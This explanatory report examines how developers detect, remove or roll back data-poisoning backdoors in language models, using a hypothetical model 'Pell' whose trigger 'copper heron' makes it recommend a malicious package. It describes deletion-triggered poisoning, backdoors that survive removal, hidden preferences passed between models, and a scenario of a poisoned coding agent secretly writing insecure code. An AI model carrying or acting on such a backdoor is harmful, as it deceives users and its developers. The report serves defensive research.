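The researchers put the *BadNets* trigger on 1% of the training images, or 500 images in the smaller of their main tests. Removing the poisoned images they had identified and retraining from scratch had no effect on the backdoor until they had identified at least 80% of the poison. Even at 80%, 100 poisoned images remain in the smaller test, and the new model can learn the backdoor from the images that were missed. Most of the unlearning methods tested also failed, because they imitate this kind of retraining or rely on the remaining data.

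Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, did much better. For each weight, it compares

importance = (effect of the weight on the known poison) / (effect of the weight on the other data)

and shrinks the weights for which this ratio is unusually high. It removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. The price was 8.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on a dataset with ten classes, where the network had started at 90.5%, and 3.3 points on one with 100 classes. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified SSD to be less sensitive to outliers and report an average loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the original.

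When Goel and colleagues instead swapped the labels of half the pictures in two classes, such as cats and dogs, SSD did nothing to stop the network confusing the two. This may be because there was no small group of weights to shrink. With the backdoor, a few weights had importance ratios of around 800, and shrinking them broke the link between the trigger and the false label. With the swapped labels, no weight had a ratio as high as 200. A general bias planted through web pages may resemble the swapped labels more than the backdoor, though nobody has shown this for language models.

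In these tests, the known samples were a random selection of the poison. A developer who inspects random pages would get such a selection, but one who follows up a complaint about a single website might not. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that the task gets harder as the identified share falls.

A reader could notice "copper heron" from just 25 of Pell's 250 tutorials, and the developer could then search for the other 225 and train Pell to ignore the phrase. SSD would be more useful against poison that people can't spot by reading, like the innocent-looking answers in *Phantom Transfer*, but those answers seem to spread their effect over thousands of examples and perhaps over many weights.

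Deleting data can trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds samples that together have almost no effect, then asks for some of them to be removed. The removed samples had been cancelling out the poison, so it now takes effect. Pell's attacker might publish the tutorials alongside pages where "copper heron" precedes neutral advice, then demand removal of the neutral pages on copyright grounds. Nobody seems to have tried this on a language model, but the risk is a reason to test a model after honouring a deletion request.

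### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

Developers may be able to remove some backdoors without identifying them. Bouger and colleagues' main result is that training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes stopped other triggers from working too. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing either the German backdoor or one of the backdoors that change capital letters also suppressed the French one, but removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact.

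To explain the difference, they measured how much each part of the model changed. Take the French backdoor as an example. They gave the model texts containing the French trigger and recorded how far the activity of each part shifted after they had removed the French backdoor directly. They then recorded the shifts caused by removing another backdoor and compared the two:

distance = sum over all parts of |shift from the other removal − shift from the French removal|

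This is called the Cross Activation Shift Distance. When the distance was small, the French backdoor had usually stopped working. The attack success rate changed little until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped steeply. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate ranged from about 0.7 to 0.95.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the points are successive stages of the same training runs. The measure also adds up the size of each change and ignores its direction. Most importantly, developers can calculate it only if they know a backdoor's trigger and have already removed that backdoor. It can help explain why removing one backdoor affected another, but developers can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

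The researchers suggest a kind of vaccination: developers plant harmless backdoors and later remove them in the hope of also removing an attacker's. The most encouraging evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. In the model with 8 billion weights, removing one of these also removed the other. Removing a lower-case backdoor planted much later also affected the language backdoors, so removing one backdoor can affect others planted at a different stage of training.

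There are two reasons for caution. First, nearly all of the planted triggers were strings of three rare words, and the models may just have learned to ignore such strings. When Bouger and colleagues changed one backdoor's trigger to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on it, although removing either of these two backdoors had never much affected the other. Second, the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived almost every removal aimed at a different type. Pell's recommendation of one particular package may be more like a fixed sentence than a change of language.

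Other recent methods don't rely on this spillover, but Bouger and colleagues note that these methods typically need the trigger, a clean model for comparison or a lot of computing power. They cite a 2026 method by Li and Kim that is meant to work without prior knowledge or a clean reference model.

### Cleaning the data at every update

A system that keeps learning could acquire a new backdoor soon after a repair. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore clean the data for each task before the system learns from it. Their image classifier keeps a large shared network frozen and adds a small network, called an expert, for each new task. Freezing each expert after it is trained prevents forgetting, but it also prevents later training from removing any backdoor the expert has learned.

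As in activation clustering, the program sorts the pictures in each class into two groups, but it usually treats the more tightly packed group as suspicious instead of the smaller one. It trains the new expert on the other group, then uses the experts trained so far to propose new labels for the suspicious pictures. It accepts a new label only if

1 − cos(gradient for the picture, typical gradient for its new class)

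is below a threshold, such as 0.5. The expert then trains on the clean and relabelled pictures together. The "selective recovery" in the paper's subtitle refers to this rescue of suspicious pictures. It doesn't restore knowledge that the system has lost.

With 5% of every task poisoned, the new method kept the attack success rate at or below 1.2% in nine tests, which included Guo and colleagues' attack on stable neurons. After ordinary fine-tuning, the *BadNets* trigger still worked 18% to 34% of the time, depending on the dataset. However, the comparison gives the new method an advantage because its experts had five extra rounds of training. Each of the main results also comes from a single run.

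It is also unclear how much the relabelling contributes. In one test it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. In another, averaged over three runs, the system reached 91.4% without relabelling and 91.2% with it. The tests seem to differ in how the system chose an expert for each picture, which may explain the different results.

Lin and colleagues did not test their defence against attackers who know about it and make their pictures less alike. The defence also needs labelled classes, which web text lacks, and it can't repair an expert that has already learned a backdoor.

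### How would the defender know that the backdoor is gone?

If the developer knows the trigger, checking a repair is simple. Pell's developer can compare answers with and without "copper heron". It is important to repeat the test after every update, because a backdoor that still works 6% of the time could recover during later training.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. Ordinary safety tests and phrases that resemble the trigger are poor substitutes, as the sleeper agents showed. A scanner can look for the backdoor before and after the repair, but a clean result afterwards is evidence of success only if the scanner found the backdoor beforehand.

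Control triggers can at least test a repair method, just as they can test a scanner, provided that the team making the repair doesn't know the phrases. Even if 20 planted phrases all stop working, a method that fails on 14% of such backdoors would achieve this about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 5%

That calculation treats the 20 phrases as independent tests, but experiments by Bouger and colleagues suggest that similar backdoors can disappear together. Twenty phrases planted by the same team in the same way might therefore amount to only a few independent tests. The developer would learn more by varying the triggers, the payloads and the stage of training at which the model learns them, but would still have to guess what the attacker's backdoor is like.

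## When is rollback or full retraining the right remedy, and what does it cost?

Rollback can remove a backdoor that nobody has found. If Pell trained on the first tallybrook tutorial in March, a checkpoint from February does not have the backdoor, even if the developer never learns that "copper heron" is the trigger. But the developer must know when the poison arrived and must have kept an earlier checkpoint. Pell also loses everything it has learned since that checkpoint, unless the developer retrains it on the later data, which still contains the tutorials.

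Retraining from scratch is the most expensive remedy, but it too works poorly when the defender has identified only part of the poison, as Goel and colleagues found. In similar tests by Schoepf and Foster, retraining removed 40.68% of the poison overall, compared with 93.72% for their unlearning method.

### The steps of a recovery

1. Stop all updates, including those that use feedback, and keep copies of the current model, data and logs as evidence. An older checkpoint can answer users in the meantime.
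2. Find the earliest poisoned document in the training data.
3. Return to the newest checkpoint from before the model trained on that document.
4. Remove the poison from all the data collected since.
5. Train the model again on what remains, in the original order.
6. Test the result with the trigger, if it is known, and with the questions used on earlier checkpoints.
7. Block the source before the next crawl.

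Pell's developer should search each new crawl for the tutorials' text as well as their addresses. Blocking one web address would miss any copies that the attacker or other sites publish elsewhere. Old Common Crawl snapshots also keep pages that their owners have since deleted.

The dates of the poisoned documents are a safer guide to when an attack began than testing old checkpoints until one no longer responds to the trigger. Such tests show when the backdoor started to work, which may be later than when the poison arrived. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the two largest models needed somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents before they produced gibberish. If an attacker gets 20 tutorials into each of Pell's updates, the checkpoint after the fifth poisoned update has trained on 100 of them and might still pass the test. If the developer rolls back to that checkpoint, a few poisoned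 tutorials overlooked in the later data could complete the backdoor.

Pawlak and colleagues automate part of the process by restoring the previous checkpoint whenever a task looks poisoned. With their simplest alarm threshold, they caught 80% of the poisoned tasks when they had distorted every class of picture and 60% when they had distorted half the classes. They report accuracies of 92.3% and 86.2%, but a test that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%, because 92% of the tasks were clean. Their figures imply that about half of the rollbacks would have discarded clean data when every class was distorted, and more than two thirds when half were. It would therefore be better to set a suspicious task aside for inspection than to discard it.

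### What has to go back with the weights

Restoring the weights leaves poison in other places from which Pell can learn it again. The tutorials may still be in the store of old examples used for replay, and in answers Pell wrote that the developer saved as synthetic training data. Users' ratings are suspect too, because a thumbs-up for a tallybrook recommendation may have taught the reward model to prefer it. The search index and any agent memories need to be cleaned or restored separately.

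The training program also stores the optimiser state, a set of running averages from recent training that affect how it next changes the weights. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, points out that two models with the same weights but different optimiser states will learn differently from then on. A developer who restored old weights but kept the current optimiser state would carry over some of the effects of the poisoned training, so both should come from the same checkpoint.

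Other models may have learned from Pell, since developers often train a small model on a large one's answers. Draganov and colleagues showed that a hidden preference can pass between models through answers that contain no reference to it, so finding no "tallybrook" in those answers would not prove that the smaller model is clean. The developer needs a record of which models trained on Pell's output, and should roll each one back to a point before it first trained on answers from a poisoned checkpoint.

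Rollback also can't undo what the model has already done for its users. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent, poisoned by Chinese intelligence operatives, that writes subtly insecure code for nine months before its developer finds out. Government and industry then have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell the safe code from the rest. The scenario is extreme, but Pell's developer would face a smaller version of it. Everyone who installed tallybrook would have to remove it and change their passwords, and the developer could warn them only if it had logged who received the recommendation.

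### Tracing a bad answer to its source

An investigation often starts with a single bad answer. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) present what they believe is the first method for tracing such an answer back to the poisoned training data. They worked mainly with image classifiers and measured precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned images that the method flags.

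An older technique, influence functions, estimates how much each training image contributed to the mistake. On a *BadNets* attack with 50,000 small photographs, its precision and recall were both below 69%. Shan and colleagues attribute these low scores to the way poisoned images work as a group, with each one contributing very little. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, the technique had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

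They therefore search for groups of innocent images and remove them. For each image, their program estimates how the weights in the network's final layer would change if the network forgot it. The program sorts the images into two clusters with similar changes, then fine-tunes a copy of the network to forget one cluster. It measures the network's error on the input that caused the mistake, counting the attacker's label as the right answer. The cluster is innocent if

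error after forgetting the cluster ≤ error before

because the network is then at least as sure of the attacker's answer without it. The program sets the innocent cluster aside, divides the remaining images again, and stops when it can remove no more.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method's precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8%. The ImageNet tests took between 142 and 202 minutes. But the *BadNets* tests poisoned 10% of the training images, which is a much larger group to find than 250 pages in a crawl. Even with a precision of 99.1%, the method wrongly flagged more than 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs. It also needs the complete training data and the exact input that caused the mistake.

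*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports similar success with language models on a small scale. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples, and in 250 of these they put the trigger "TY" before the instruction and changed the sentiment of the answer. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, their method used gradients of the model's internal representations to find the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Other gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were similar. *DATE-LM* (2025) benchmarks such methods on language models, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies tracing to models that have become less safe.

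Pretraining data is much harder to trace. Computing a full gradient for every document takes about as much work as training on all of them again, which the developer hoped to avoid. An ordinary text search takes far less computation. Pell's developer could search the crawls for "tallybrook", sort the results by date, and apply a gradient-based method only to those. The search would miss poison that never contains the payload, and the developer might then have to accept a rough date.

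In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the weight changes to a central server. An investigator therefore has to find a malicious participant instead of a document. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this. A server that has stored everyone's past changes can use them to estimate a clean model, but the stored changes also expose the participants' histories to whoever runs the server (*PDLRecover*, 2025).

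### Records that make rollback possible

Before returning to an old checkpoint, a developer must know what data it was trained on and that nobody has altered the file since. A signed record of each update can establish both. It contains the hashes of the starting checkpoint, the dataset version, the training code with its settings, and the resulting checkpoint. Because each record includes the hash of the checkpoint before it, anyone can follow the records from the deployed model back to the first training run. Abdullah X warns that hashes don't protect against a malicious operator who controls both the files and their recorded hashes. A separate team should therefore hold the signing key and a copy of the records.

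A dataset version is a fixed list of the documents in one update, with the hash, web address and collection date of each. The developer can search these lists to find the first update that included a tallybrook tutorial, but can't use them to show that the documents are harmless.

An insider might also declare one dataset and train on another. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an auditor repeat each training step on the declared data, changing only the model's final layer or layers. If the result differs too much from the trainer's, the auditor rejects the step. This would identify the step where the tampering occurred, and each check takes about a third as long as the training step. The test models had at most about 1.5 billion weights, and at least 10% of each poisoned batch was malicious. The check would not catch the tallybrook tutorials, because they are in the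 declared data and the auditor would train on them too.

Abdullah X records training in still more detail. The program stores 32 bytes, including the random seed and learning rate, for every small group of examples, and keeps a separate list of the examples' order. To delete examples, it replays training from a clean checkpoint and replaces each deleted example with a dummy that has zero weight. The dummies keep the other examples in their original positions, because moving them would produce a different model. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched a separate reference run bit for bit. The records for the largest model took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

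This precision is more useful to an auditor than to a developer who just wants a clean model. Abdullah X demonstrated it only on single processors. If Pell's developer deletes only 200 of the 250 poisoned tutorials, the replay will also train Pell on the other 50 again, in their original places.

### Replaying 22 updates or starting again

Suppose Pell's developer now updates the weights every week and saves a checkpoint after every fourth update. The first poisoned pages arrive in update 12, and the developer discovers the backdoor after update 30. Checkpoint 12 already contains poison, so the last clean one is checkpoint 8, and the developer must replay updates 9 to 30:

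30 − 8 = 22 updates

Updates 9 to 11 were clean and need replaying only because the developer saved no checkpoint after update 11. Saving one every week would have reduced the number of updates to replay to 19. Deleting old checkpoints would have done more harm, because if the developer had kept only the latest five (12, 16, 20, 24 and 28), all five would have been poisoned, making rollback impossible.

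Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but a rough estimate is possible with a common rule of thumb:

arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

We assume Pell has 500 billion weights and an original training set of 11 trillion tokens, the combination Carlini and colleagues cite. We also assume that each weekly update adds 10 billion tokens, and that a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour. For comparison, the table includes training Pell to ignore "copper heron", assuming this would take no more text than Bouger and colleagues used on much smaller models.

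| Remedy | Tokens | Computing cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in place | 84 million | $350 | 1 minute |
| Replaying 22 updates | 220 billion | $0.9 million | 2 days |
| Full retraining, including all 30 updates | 11.3 trillion | $47 million | 98 days |

The dollar figures depend on the assumed prices and leave out staff, testing and the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. The ratios are more reliable because they depend only on the number of tokens. Replaying the updates costs about a fiftieth as much as full retraining. Finding the poisoned pages in 19 weeks of crawls could easily take longer than the two days of computing.

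Rollback is cheap here because the attack began late. For deleted documents at random positions in a single training run, Abdullah X calculates that the share of the run to be repeated is, on average, about

m / (m + 1)

where m is the number of documents. This is half the run for one document and 99.6% for 250. When a random 5% of the examples had to go, replaying the training of the 2.8-billion-weight model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. If the poison was already scattered through Pell's first pretraining run, rollback would save almost nothing.

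### Training in separate parts

Some designs limit how much of a system one document can affect. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2019 paper with the same title as the survey mentioned earlier, proposes one called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Each model learns from its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves its weights before each slice. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, starting from the weights saved before that document's slice. With 20 shards, this takes at most a twentieth of the work of retraining everything.

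Scattered poison defeats this. If 250 poisoned pages fall at random into 20 shards, the chance that any shard escapes is at most

20 × (19/20)^250 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 18,500, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) likewise lists deletions from several shards at once among SISA's limitations. Researchers still use it as a cheaper alternative to full retraining. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), for example, compares the two in models that summarise text. The slices can also help if they follow the calendar, because each model then has to go back only to the slice before the attack began.

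Sharding might even stop the backdoor from forming. Each of the 20 models would train on only 12 or 13 of the poisoned pages, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiment. The attacker would have to place about 5,000 pages to give every model the 250 that worked. This is an inference from separate experiments and needs a direct test. The drawbacks are that each model learns from only a twentieth of the text and the developer has to run all 20 for every answer.

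Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned separate training into a mathematical guarantee. They divide the training examples into partitions using a hash of each example, so adding or removing one example changes only one partition. They then train a classifier on each partition and let the classifiers vote. Apart from ties, the result cannot change as long as the number of added or removed examples is no more than

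(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

since each corrupted classifier can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. To guarantee an answer against 250 insertions, the winner needs a lead of 500 votes. Even if every classifier agrees, the developer needs just over 500 partitions to be safe in case of a tie. If the winner gets 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the developer needs about 1,000.

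Such small partitions produce weak classifiers, except on easy tasks. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test results against more than 500 insertions or deletions. The figure was 20 for German traffic signs and nine for small photographs of ordinary objects. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger doesn't mislead a classifier trained on clean data.

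The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes one poisoned example can control a whole classifier. A bigger problem for Pell is that the models must vote on a fixed set of labels, and hundreds of language models would rarely write the same answer word for word.

### Using the dates of the data

An attacker who automates the work can exceed almost any limit on the number of poisoned pages. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measure attacks by time:

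earliness = end of data collection − date of the first poisoned sample + 1

duration = date of the last poisoned sample − date of the first + 1

In the example with weekly updates, the attack has an earliness of 30 − 12 + 1 = 19 weeks when the developer discovers it. If the attacker is still publishing then, the attack's duration is also 19 weeks.

Their defence trains one classifier for each period and combines the votes of the most recent ones. Suppose 24 classifiers are each trained on a single month of data, and 18 vote for one answer and six for another. An attacker who was active for five months can change at most five votes, so the original answer still wins by 13 to 11, however many samples the attacker planted. Once the developer knows which months were poisoned, they can leave those classifiers out of the vote without retraining anything.

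Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. With 24 monthly classifiers, the guarantee covered a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Even without an attacker, the best undefended classifier was right only 54% of the time. Training on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month lowered accuracy on world news from 59.0% to 25.6% but raised it on college news from 42.3% to 57.3%. A rolled-back Pell would probably become outdated just as unevenly across topics.

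The guarantee assumes that attackers can't choose the dates attached to their samples. A web page can display any publication date, so Pell's developer should use the day their own crawler first collected the text. The classifiers in the experiment also shared RoBERTa, an existing language model that turned each headline into numbers. Poison in RoBERTa could have affected every vote, and in a system like Pell most of the knowledge is in such a shared part. The defence also doesn't help much against a campaign that continues for years, as the Pravda network's has.

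### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends first on what the developer has been able to find out.

| Situation | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| The trigger and the poisoned pages are known | Repair in place and retest after every update |
| The date and the poisoned pages are known, but the repair fails or the damage is a general bias | Roll back and replay the cleaned data |
| The date is known, but the poisoned pages can't be separated from the rest | Roll back and leave out later data from untrusted sources |
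| The poisoned pages are known, but no clean checkpoint exists and repair fails | Retrain from scratch on the cleaned data |
| Neither the date nor the pages are known | Restrict what the model can do and keep investigating |

Developers can combine these remedies. On the day of the discovery, Pell's developer could train Pell to ignore "copper heron", then prepare a rollback in case the tutorials also taught it something else.

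If both repair and rollback are possible, repair is the better choice when

(extra chance that the backdoor survives) × (harm if it does) < cost of rollback − cost of repair

Rollback can fail too, so full retraining should be judged by how much further it lowers the chance that the backdoor survives. Suppose a surviving backdoor would cause $50 million of harm. At the prices above, rollback is worth its extra cost if it lowers the chance of survival by more than 1.8 percentage points. Full retraining would have to lower it by about another 92 points to be worth choosing over rollback. If the harm were $5 billion, as it might be for a model that writes code for banks and power stations, a further reduction of less than one point would be enough. Retraining can achieve either reduction only if the developer first removes the poison from the data.
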